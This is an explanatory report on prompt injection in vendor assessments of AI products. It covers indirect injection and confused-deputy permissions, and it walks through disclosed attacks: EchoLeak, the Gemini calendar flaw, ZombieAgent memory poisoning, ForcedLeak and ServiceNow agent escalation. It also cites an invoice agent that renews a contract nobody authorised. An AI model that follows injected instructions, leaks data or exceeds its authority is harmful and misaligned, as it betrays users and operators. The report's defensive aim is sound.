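# Prompt injection in vendor assessment: testing AI features and deciding which AI actions need user confirmation

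## What prompt injection is and what a vendor assessment must establish

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Language models are programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive, and software companies now build them into business products to sort email, summarise documents and answer customers. An AI feature is any part of a product in which a model reads data, answers or acts. An agent is an AI feature that chooses and carries out steps with tools, with little human direction between steps. A company that buys such a product lets a model read text written by strangers, and often lets it act on the company's data. In a vendor assessment, the buyer examines the supplier and its product to decide whether this is acceptable, before signing a contract and again while the contract runs.

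### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user writes the injected text. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the model reads, such as an email, a ticket or a web page, and whoever wrote it doesn't need access to the product.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives a good example of indirect prompt injection. A recruiter's software gives a model each CV, with instructions to score it against the job requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model reads it and may follow it. The candidate did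 this without logging in to the recruiter's system or stealing a password.

The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, says that images attached to emails can carry such instructions too, and that internal systems face the same attack as public chatbots. It distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model past its built-in safety rules, for instance to obtain dangerous material. This distinction helps buyers judge a vendor's answers about prompt injection, because figures on how often the model refuses harmful requests address jailbreaking instead.

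### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security staff new to prompt injection tend to class it with SQL injection, and David C wrote the NCSC post to dissuade them. Many programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written web shop might insert a visitor's search text directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name, the database runs it as part of the command. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that attackers have used SQL injection to steal or destroy data, knock services offline and, in some cases, run their own code.

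A parameterised query removes the flaw. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database parses the command without using that text. The database then treats the text only as a value, so even if the visitor enters valid SQL, it searches for a product with that name instead of running the SQL.

A language model has no such gap. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around the CV and tell the model that everything between them is data. This makes an attack harder, but the markers and that instruction are also tokens, which the model processes together with the rest. The main lines of research try to detect injected instructions, train models to rank real instructions above anything found in data, or label the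 data more clearly. David C points out that all of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not itself make one. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can always find another wording.

The NCSC post therefore concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The cautious wording is right, since the argument rests on how current models work and doesn't prove that every possible model would be vulnerable. This uncertainty hardly matters to a buyer, because a contract signed this year covers the models of the next few years, and for those the realistic aim is to make a successful attack less likely and to limit what it can do. David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where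 a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The history of SQL injection is some reason to act quickly. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of leaks, even though that problem had a clean technical remedy. The NCSC has since extended its advice to agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC urged sandboxing (confining an agent so that its operator controls what it can communicate with), oversight and tight access controls. This advice is interim, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, and formal guidance is still to come.

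### The confused deputy

David C suggests that prompt injection is better compared to a confused deputy than to SQL injection. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges for them. The term is older than the web and comes from a "nearly true story" in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

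Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics about its own use. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write debugging output over the billing records.

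It is hard to say which line of code was at fault. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep one master's authority separate from the other's. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the user's output. A user without permission to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

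The remedy depends on the compiler having separate code for writing statistics and for writing the user's output, so that a programmer can give each a different authority. A language model has no such separation. It processes the operator's instructions and a stranger's in the same sequence and produces a single decision about what to do next, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a deputy that passes on a request without preserving where it came from, and so appears to be its source. If a customer's message prompts an AI feature to order a refund, the payment system receives the order as the AI feature's own and cannot detect that it originated in the message.

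If a feature only scores CVs, the damage from prompt injection is limited to a bad score and whatever a person does because of it. The damage can be much greater if the model can also call tools. David C's rule for estimating the worst case is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

### What a vendor assessment is

Vendor assessments already have a settled form. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by US bank regulators in June 2023, is one of the fuller public descriptions. The regulators restated it for small banks in the Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management*. Banks still work from it, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) calls it a "strong foundation". The guidance applies only to banking, but companies in other industries do something similar on a smaller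 scale.

The regulators say a vendor assessment can involve specialists in compliance, risk and technology, as well as lawyers and, where the buyer lacks the knowledge, outside help. The main assessment happens before the contract is signed, while the buyer can still walk away, and further reviews follow because risks change. How thorough the assessment is depends on what the vendor will do. A firm that handles customers' money gets more scrutiny than one that prints the staff newsletter.

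The evidence in a vendor assessment is mostly documents. The buyer sends a questionnaire about the supplier's security practices, and the supplier returns it with an independent auditor's report on its controls, perhaps a certificate, and often the summary of a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system, reported with findings and their severity. Many vendors also offer a trial account. *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026), a short guide from the US standards institute, divides the assessment of a technology supplier into foreign ownership or influence, the provenance of products, resilience, foundational cyber practices and the tiers of the supply chain. A buyer could assess an AI feature under foundational cyber practices, but nothing in the five headings would prompt them to do so.

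### A support-desk assistant

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer is about to buy support-desk software with an AI assistant. Customers write in by email or web form, each message becomes a ticket, and the assistant reads the ticket and handles as much of it as it can. The assistant can take seven actions, where an action is anything an AI feature causes outside its own text output.

| Action | What happens when it runs |
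|---|---|
| Search past tickets | The assistant retrieves earlier tickets, including those of other customers |
| Draft a reply | The product saves a proposed answer for an employee to read |
| Send a reply | An email leaves the company |
| Open a link | The product fetches a web address |
| Issue a refund | Money goes to a customer |
| Change a customer's email address | Future messages, password resets among them, go to the new address |
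| Export the ticket list | The product writes all tickets to a file |

Suppose somebody opens a ticket about a late parcel and hides an instruction where an employee would not notice it, telling the assistant to change the email address on another customer's account, and the assistant complies. Each piece of the vendor's evidence may still have been accurate when the buyer read it.

The questionnaire asked whether the vendor encrypts data, screens its staff and patches its servers, and the vendor truthfully answered yes. The UK's Local Government Association warns that a survey alone will most likely need further investigation, because suppliers misread questions or give too little detail. A certificate may also cover the company but not the product. For example, UK Government Security reminds public bodies that Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme, does not assure the specific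 products or services a certified firm supplies.

The penetration testers may have done excellent work. They tried to log in as someone else, read another customer's records and slip SQL into the web form, and they failed each time. The person who wrote the ticket tried none of this and used the form for its intended purpose, submitting a ticket. Buyers seem to be starting to notice the gap. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security testers, has launched a separate standard for testing AI systems, and its chief executive told Professional Security that members' clients were asking for more information about their AI testing credentials. CREST has an accreditation to promote, so this is weak evidence of how often ordinary tests leave AI features out, but it fits the example.

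During the trial, the retailer's employees gave the assistant a few dozen old tickets, none of them from an attacker, and liked the drafts. The log would not have revealed the attack afterwards either, because it shows the assistant changing an address, which it has permission to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a similar scenario. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive access to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the company is slow to find out.

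The bank regulators' general advice already covers such a gap, though they did not write it with language models in mind. They ask banks to consider whether the scope of an audit report or certificate is relevant to the activity they are buying. Where a supplier cannot or will not provide what a bank needs, the bank should record the limitation and then look for other information, add controls of its own or consider another supplier. To do that for an AI feature, the retailer has to know what information it is missing. It needs answers to three questions:

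1. What can reach the model?
2. What can the model do?
3. What stands between the two?

For the support-desk assistant, the answer to the first question includes the text of every ticket, so anyone with an email address can send text to the model. It also includes attachments, past tickets and any web page the assistant opens. The answer to the second question is in the table, provided the vendor's list is complete.

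The third takes the most work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the company using it cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. For the change of email address, the vendor might point to a screen where an employee approves each change, or to a rule in ordinary program code that limits the assistant to the account of whoever opened the ticket. If the vendor can point only to an instruction telling the model to be careful with customer accounts, whoever writes the next ticket can try to override that instruction too.

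## How outside text becomes an action in a vendor's product

Five things have to happen before a stranger's ticket can change another customer's email address. The stranger writes the text, the product retrieves it, and the text enters the model's context alongside the user's request. The model then produces a tool call or other output that triggers an action, and the action reaches a system or an outsider. A defender can intervene at every step, but can do much more at some steps than at others.

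### The five steps

A support desk exists to receive messages from strangers, so the retailer can do little about the first step. Spam filters look mostly for malware and known fraud, so an injected instruction, which is only text, can get past them. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a security company's account of flaws it found in ChatGPT, lists ways to hide such text from people but not from the model, including white letters on a white background, a tiny font and a footer that nobody reads. The product can counter these by removing any text that an employee's screen would not show, but an attacker can also write a visible instruction that looks like ordinary business.

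Some products retrieve outside text immediately, as when each new ticket starts the assistant. In others, the text waits in a mailbox or folder until a user asks a question. The software then searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can make retrieval more likely by writing a long message that touches on many subjects. A vendor can let the buyer exclude content from outside the company, but the assistant then cannot answer questions about that content. The product should also record which items it retrieved for each request, so that someone can trace an odd action back to the ticket that caused it.

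A model's context is everything it receives before it responds. For an agent, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the tools have returned so far (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*). A vendor can run a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise injected instructions, on outside text before the model reads it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, a paper partly by Microsoft's security response staff, explain that classifiers struggle because whether an instruction is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. Suppose a document tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has followed an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has done its job if the user asked it to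 carry out the document's instructions. A classifier that sees only the document can't distinguish the two cases. It can also miss an attack split across several documents, each harmless by itself.

In the fourth step, the model produces text in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to give it. Ordinary program code reads this text and runs the tool. A defender has the most control at this point because code can apply fixed rules, such as limiting the assistant to the account of whoever opened the ticket. The rules have to cover the values as well as the tool's name because, as Chang and colleagues point out, an expected payment can still go to the wrong account. Some outputs cause actions without a tool call. In one case from Chang and colleagues, a model in a command-line program on a Mac answered a question about a spreadsheet, and an injected instruction in one cell made it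 add special characters to the answer. The terminal interpreted those characters and sent a network request containing other customers' data.

Where the action starts determines what a defender can observe at the last step. A company can restrict and log the addresses its own computers contact. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that began with hidden instructions in an email. The feature searched the user's inbox for sensitive data, then visited an attacker's web address that contained the data. The request came from the vendor's servers, so a customer monitoring its own browsers and laptops might have seen nothing. With a hosted product, the vendor may hold the only record of such a request.

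### Entry points

For each AI feature, a buyer needs a list of the places it takes text from and the people who can write there.

| Entry point | Who can write the text | What a buyer may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The product may retrieve an old message months later |
| Ticket | Any customer, or anyone posing as one | Employees may copy the text into internal notes |
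| Attachment or shared file | Whoever made or last edited it | Employees upload outside files themselves |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send one | The description field has room for long instructions |
| Web page | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | A review on a reputable site is still a stranger's text |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes the tool | The model receives it among the developer's instructions |
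| Stored memory | Anyone whose text led the model to save something | The product may not record where the saved text came from |

Tool descriptions are easy to forget because users rarely see them. They describe to the model what each tool does and how to call it, and Choi and colleagues note that they typically sit in the developer's standing instructions. If a vendor connects a tool made by another company, those instructions also include that company's text. Chang and colleagues describe a related attack on a "skill", a file of instructions that a user adds to an agent. The attacker inserted invisible characters into a legitimate security skill from OpenAI's curated collection. When a user who trusted the altered skill ran it in Anthropic's Claude, the invisible text directed Claude to run a command of the attacker's choice.

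Each new connection also adds risk. Radware points out that any application linked to ChatGPT, such as Slack or Google Drive, can both supply data to steal and deliver the instructions to steal it.

### Outbound channels

Loading an image can leak data, though less obviously than sending an email. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the browser requests it from the address in the model's answer. If the model has added a customer's phone number to that address, the number ends up in the log of whoever runs the server. The user sees only a picture or a broken image, and doesn't have to click anything. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

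An AI feature can also leak data through its own web browsing. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes how an injected instruction made Google's assistant send the user's saved details and location to an attacker by including them in a web address it requested. The assistant did not ask for confirmation. Google already had protections against leaks through images, but they did not cover the browsing tool.

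Data can also leave through a record that an outsider can read. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, an agent copied information from private code repositories into a public one while working on an issue a stranger had filed. The security firm Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, counts any field, log, database entry or file the model can write to as a potential channel.

Blocking one method can leave a close variant open. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address, so it could open addresses only exactly as it found them. Radware showed that ChatGPT could still leak data through which supplied addresses it opened and in what order.

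"Open a link" can send data to an outside server, although it looks like the least harmful of the seven actions in the retailer's table. "Draft a reply" may also do this if the employee's screen loads images when it displays the draft.

### The lethal trifecta

In the blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Simon Willison (2025) applies his phrase "lethal trifecta" to products that combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from such a product by writing text that instructs the model which data to take and where to send it. Willison wrote that he had already seen this type of attack in a dozen products.

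Buyers can apply the rule without knowing how any particular attack works. It also shows them what to change, since removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. The support-desk assistant meets all three because it can search other customers' tickets, reads whatever strangers write, and can send replies and open links. The retailer can't remove the strangers' text without closing the support desk, but it can ask the vendor to restrict the assistant's access rights to tickets from the customer who wrote in, or to let it open only addresses on a fixed list.

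The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants a refund just needs an assistant that reads the ticket and can issue refunds, without access to private data or a way to send it out. A buyer who checks only for the trifecta would approve an assistant that can't leak data, even if an attacker could use it to get a refund.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. The original disclosure, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes an attack that started with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email touched on, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Following instructions injected in the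 email, Copilot put the most sensitive item in its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser then loaded the image, which sent the item to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had defences at several of these points, and each failed separately. Its classifier missed the email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise one alternative way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source.

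Aim's term for the attack, "zero-click", can mislead because the employee still had to use Copilot, although they did not have to open the email or click anything. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), assumes a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally in normal work. Training staff to spot suspicious emails would not have helped. According to Ravia, neither would any setting available to a customer's administrator.

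Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under "command injection", so a buyer who searches a vendor's past vulnerabilities for "prompt injection" could miss it.

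A buyer assessing Copilot before the purchase would not have found the faulty link filter, but could have asked whether Copilot put outside mail and confidential files into the same context, and whether a customer could prevent this. The buyer could also have asked whether the chat window loaded anything from outside addresses. Microsoft could have replied truthfully that the window allowed only approved domains, and the buyer would then have needed to ask whether any service on those domains would fetch other addresses.

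### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw in the way Google's Gemini assistant used Google Calendar. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's report. The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini read the relevant calendar events, including the attacker's. It then created a new event, wrote a summary of the target's private meetings into the description, and told the target that the time was free.

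The data stayed in Google Calendar. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, wrote that in many companies' calendar configurations the attacker could see the new event and read the data in it. A tool that watches for connections to unknown servers would have had nothing to detect. The invitation's wording would not have helped a filter either, because, as Eliyahu noted, it was plausible as a request from the user. Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw.

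Here a buyer could have found much of the risk without asking the vendor. An administrator can look up the calendar setting that controls who can see new events. The useful question for the vendor is whether the assistant can create or change events while answering a user's question. Someone who asks whether they are free on Saturday only needs the assistant to read the calendar. The buyer could also ask whether the assistant reads invitations from strangers before the user accepts them.

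### Instructions that wait in memory

In EchoLeak and the calendar flaw, the attacker's text was still in the mailbox or calendar when it took effect. Assistants with a memory save notes from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones, so an injected instruction can outlast the document it came from.

Radware's ZombieAgent attack used ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default. The user shared a file, and instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules. The first was to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The user had to share the file only once, and the rules still applied in new chats.

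OpenAI had foreseen some of this and did not let ChatGPT use memory in a conversation that had already used a connected application. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connected application. It reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware also tampered with a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. That attack sent no data out, so a defender who watched only outbound channels would have missed it.

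Chang and colleagues report that Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness. A user asked for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein and received a proper one, but the user's ordinary reply then caused Copilot to save the attacker's rule. Chang and colleagues warn that a rule from an untrusted document may later enter the context as trusted guidance. A defence that restricts what untrusted content can do in one conversation would not apply to the saved rule in the next, and deleting the document would not remove the rule.

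Standard tests are weak on delayed attacks and lasting changes. Chang and colleagues examined nine collections of test attacks and found that most concentrate on instructions that apply unconditionally and have no lasting effect. Two of the nine address memory specifically. In Sleeper Memory, the user asks for help with an outside document that also contains unrelated instructions aimed at the assistant's memory. In Trojan Hippo, the planted instruction stays inactive until the user raises a related subject in a later conversation. A buyer's own trial will also miss delayed attacks if every test stays within a single conversation. The vendor should be able to say whether text from an outside document can cause the product to save a memory, and whether an administrator can see where each memory came from and delete it.

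### False data in place of instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which planted text poses as data the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender or the result of an earlier tool call. The model treats the text as trusted data, rather than as part of its instructions as in the usual kind of prompt injection. The agent continues with the user's task but gets it wrong because it relies on facts the attacker made up.

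An attacker can write an email so that part of its body looks like a second email from a colleague. The mail software records one message and its sender, but the model receives the whole email as a single run of text and may attribute the fake part to the colleague. Conventional software can mark the punctuation in a stranger's text so that it isn't mistaken for structure. Choi and colleagues found that models often treat the marked punctuation as structure anyway, because they interpret format by likelihood rather than by strict rules.

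Researchers used false data to manipulate widely used AI products. Browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked on things the attacker had chosen. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran harmful commands because a stranger's comment appeared to come from the project's maintainer. All three companies acknowledged the reports. Against the best defences the researchers tested, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while false data succeeded in up to 50%. A vendor's good result against injected instructions is therefore little evidence that its product resists false data.

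Someone could send the retailer a ticket that ends with a fake internal note that a manager has approved a refund. The note contains no instructions, so a classifier that searches for instructions has little to detect, but the assistant may still issue the refund. Program code can prevent this by checking the retailer's own records for the approval before any refund is issued. The retailer can ask the vendor whether the product does this or relies on what the model has read.

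### Demonstrations and attacks in use

All of these attacks are researchers' demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, by which they mean that it worked on a product companies were using. They report no sign that anyone used it against customers, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise cautions that ShadowLeak is not evidence of a campaign with victims.

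*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and some investment, but it doesn't establish how many companies have lost data or money.

The lack of known victims offers limited reassurance because these attacks leave few traces where a customer would look. The flaws also stayed open after researchers reported them, for about two months with ShadowLeak, nearly three with ZombieAgent and about four with EchoLeak. Anyone else who found them could have used them in that period. When a vendor says it knows of no exploitation, the buyer should ask which logs it searched and how far back they go.

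## How permissions set the size of the damage

A buyer can work out the worst case from what the assistant is able to do, without predicting what an attacker will write in a ticket. David C's rule is to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The damage then depends on what each tool can access and do, which the vendor and the buyer can often change.

### The support-desk assistant with broad and narrow permissions

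Suppose the vendor's standard installation lets the assistant use all seven actions on any ticket and any customer account. In a narrower installation, code limits each action to the customer who opened the ticket, and the retailer has switched two actions off. The table shows what an attacker would gain in each case by using a ticket to steer the assistant.

| Action | Gain with broad permissions | Gain with narrow permissions |
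|---|---|---|
| Search past tickets | Any customer's correspondence | The attacker's own tickets |
| Draft a reply | A misleading draft, and a leak if the screen loads outside images | A misleading draft |
| Send a reply | Any text to any address, in the retailer's name | A misleading email to the attacker |
| Open a link | A way to send data to any server | Nothing, unless a site on the fixed list forwards requests |
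| Issue a refund | Any amount to any customer | A refund on the attacker's own order, up to a limit |
| Change a customer's email address | Control of any account, through a password reset | Nothing, because the action is off |
| Export the ticket list | Every ticket in one file | Nothing, because the action is off |

Broad permissions also let the attacker combine actions, such as searching for another customer's tickets and then emailing them out. With narrow permissions, the attacker can do little more than a dishonest customer could try on a human employee.

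The narrow version only works if the product knows who opened the ticket. Attackers can forge the sender of an email, which would give them the permissions of the customer they impersonate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem in a furniture retailer's chatbot. It suggests asking customers for their credentials when the chatbot is about to do something like start a return, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

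Narrow permissions also make the assistant less useful. The retailer's employees have to change addresses and export tickets themselves, and the assistant can't look up how a colleague solved the same problem for someone else.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises limiting both what an agent reads and what it can send out. It gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If an employee has to approve each reply, the agent can't send one unchecked, but it has still read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another route.

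### Whose authority the feature uses

An AI feature acts through some account, and that account's permissions limit what it can do. Vendors mostly choose among three arrangements.

A feature that runs under the signed-in user's account has that user's permissions. This stops a junior employee from using the assistant to read the payroll. It gives less protection against instructions injected by a stranger, because they take effect with an administrator's permissions if an administrator asks the question.

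A shared service account belongs to the software and serves every user. It usually needs access to anything any of them might ask for, so the vendor's code has to limit what each person can see. If that code has a gap, the feature becomes a confused deputy with all of the account's access. The logs may also show the same account name for every action.

The feature can also have its own identity, with permissions the company sets for its job. OpenAI recommends this, along with records that link each action to the agent, the task and the person who started it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies likewise advise giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and the minimum permissions for approved tasks. A separate identity makes narrow permissions possible, but a company can still grant it far more access than it needs.

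Products often get access to mail and calendars through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without the user's password. The user or an administrator approves a list of requested permissions, called scopes. The application then receives a token to send with each request, and the mail service rejects any request outside the token's scopes. Ordinary program code makes this check, so injected text can't change the result.

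If an administrator approves "read and write all mail" for the whole company, an injected email to one employee could let the attacker read, alter or delete messages in the chief executive's mailbox. If the permission is only "draft in this mailbox", the attacker could only leave a misleading draft for that employee to notice or send. A useful drafting assistant must also read the mailbox, so private messages could end up in the draft, but the assistant still couldn't access the rest of the company's mail. A mail provider may not offer a scope this narrow, in which case the vendor's code has to impose the limit and the buyer is relying on that code.

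The Australian Signals Directorate gives similar examples of permissions that are too broad, such as an email assistant that can write to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs to see only the requester's.

Even correctly set scopes don't control what an agent uses its access for. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. It tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI uses the term "excessive agency" for approved capabilities that combine into an unintended business effect. An agent with too many permissions can cause such an effect by mistake, or an attacker can use it to cause one deliberately. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists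 of common software risks, also has an entry for excessive agency in its 2025 list for language-model applications.

### When nobody checks access again

In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing scenario, the company gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions. When an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent, they gain all the access the company granted at the start, as well as the other agents' trust.

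The same guidance describes a scenario closer to the retailer's. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account information, then adds another firm's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. The software sets the component's permissions at start-up and reuses them without checking each request, so an attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions. From there the attacker reaches the billing and refund agents, because nothing separates them from the first agent.

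Both scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often this happens, but they illustrate two checks that a company can neglect. People should review an agent's permissions as its job changes, and the software should check those permissions again at every action. A buyer can test the software's check by removing an employee's access to a record and seeing whether the assistant still retrieves it for that employee.

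OpenAI's advice to use short-lived credentials, each limited to one task and one resource, addresses the same weakness, because a stolen credential then works only briefly and on one resource.

### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT tickets, and Now Assist is ServiceNow's AI platform. In 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that an attacker could use a weak Now Assist agent to reach a more powerful one. Three defaults made this possible. The available language models supported communication between agents, the product grouped agents on the same chat channel into one team, and it let the rest of the team discover each newly published agent. Users often didn't realise that their agents formed a team.

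AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket containing an injected instruction to copy in the text of a ticket the user could not read. When an administrator then used an agent that categorises tickets, it called another agent that could read and change records, and the confidential text appeared in the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used the method to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

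By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who starts the task. Here an administrator started it, so instructions in an ordinary user's text ran with the administrator's access. The permission check on the ordinary user worked correctly but didn't prevent this, because the request came from the administrator's session.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" and followed from default options. Customers therefore had to reduce the risk themselves. AppOmni advises them to have users review powerful actions before they run and to put agents in separate teams by task, so that an agent that only reads tickets can't call one that changes records. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has an interest in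 the problem, but ServiceNow's reply supports its account of the defaults.

A buyer who reads only a vendor's list of fixed vulnerabilities could miss this risk, because the vendor has no reason to list behaviour it considers intended. The buyer also needs the default settings and the vendor's instructions for securing them.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Companies can combine it with Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on a public website where visitors can leave their details. Noma Security found that an attacker could put instructions in such a form, and that Agentforce might follow them when it later processed the entry. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that the attack, which Noma named ForcedLeak, also used an expired domain that Salesforce's software still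 trusted. An outsider who registered this domain could receive customer data there.

Noma, which sells security for AI agents, reported the problem on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10 and says it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled.

Unlike the ServiceNow behaviour, this was a flaw on the vendor's side. Customers couldn't correct Salesforce's list of trusted domains, so Salesforce had to secure the expired domain. From 8 September, Salesforce also limited Agentforce to web addresses on a list of trusted URLs. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, also reports Noma's advice to search existing leads for suspicious instructions,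 since text planted before the fix could still be in the database.

The fix closed the route by which data could leave, but didn't by itself reduce what an agent could read. A customer whose agent handles new leads can still ask whether the agent needs access to the rest of the customer database.

### Rules for limiting an agent's authority

In the ServiceNow case, the agent kept an administrator's privileges while it read an ordinary user's text. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule he credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. Under this rule, the ServiceNow agent would have lost access to the confidential ticket as soon as it read the attacker's ticket. Agentforce, reading a form from an anonymous visitor, would have had no access to customer records.

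David C does not measure how much work an agent can still do under this rule. The rule would probably restrict the retailer's assistant only a little, because that assistant mostly needs the customer's own orders. It would greatly restrict an assistant that has to compare a supplier's email with confidential contracts, because the supplier has no right to read them. Attackers can also still do anything their own permissions allow, and the rule depends on the product identifying who wrote each piece of text.

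Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. It lists three properties an agent can have:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

Meta says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate without supervision. Unlike Willison's "lethal trifecta", Meta's rule also covers actions that send no data out, such as refunds, if the buyer counts the payment system as sensitive.

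Meta doesn't measure the burden on users either. It says the rule supplements least privilege (giving software only the access it needs) and that a design can follow the rule and still fail. For example, an agent without access to sensitive data could still produce false information. Meta also treats a new session as a fresh start, but a product that keeps memories can begin a session with untrusted text already in it.

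### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

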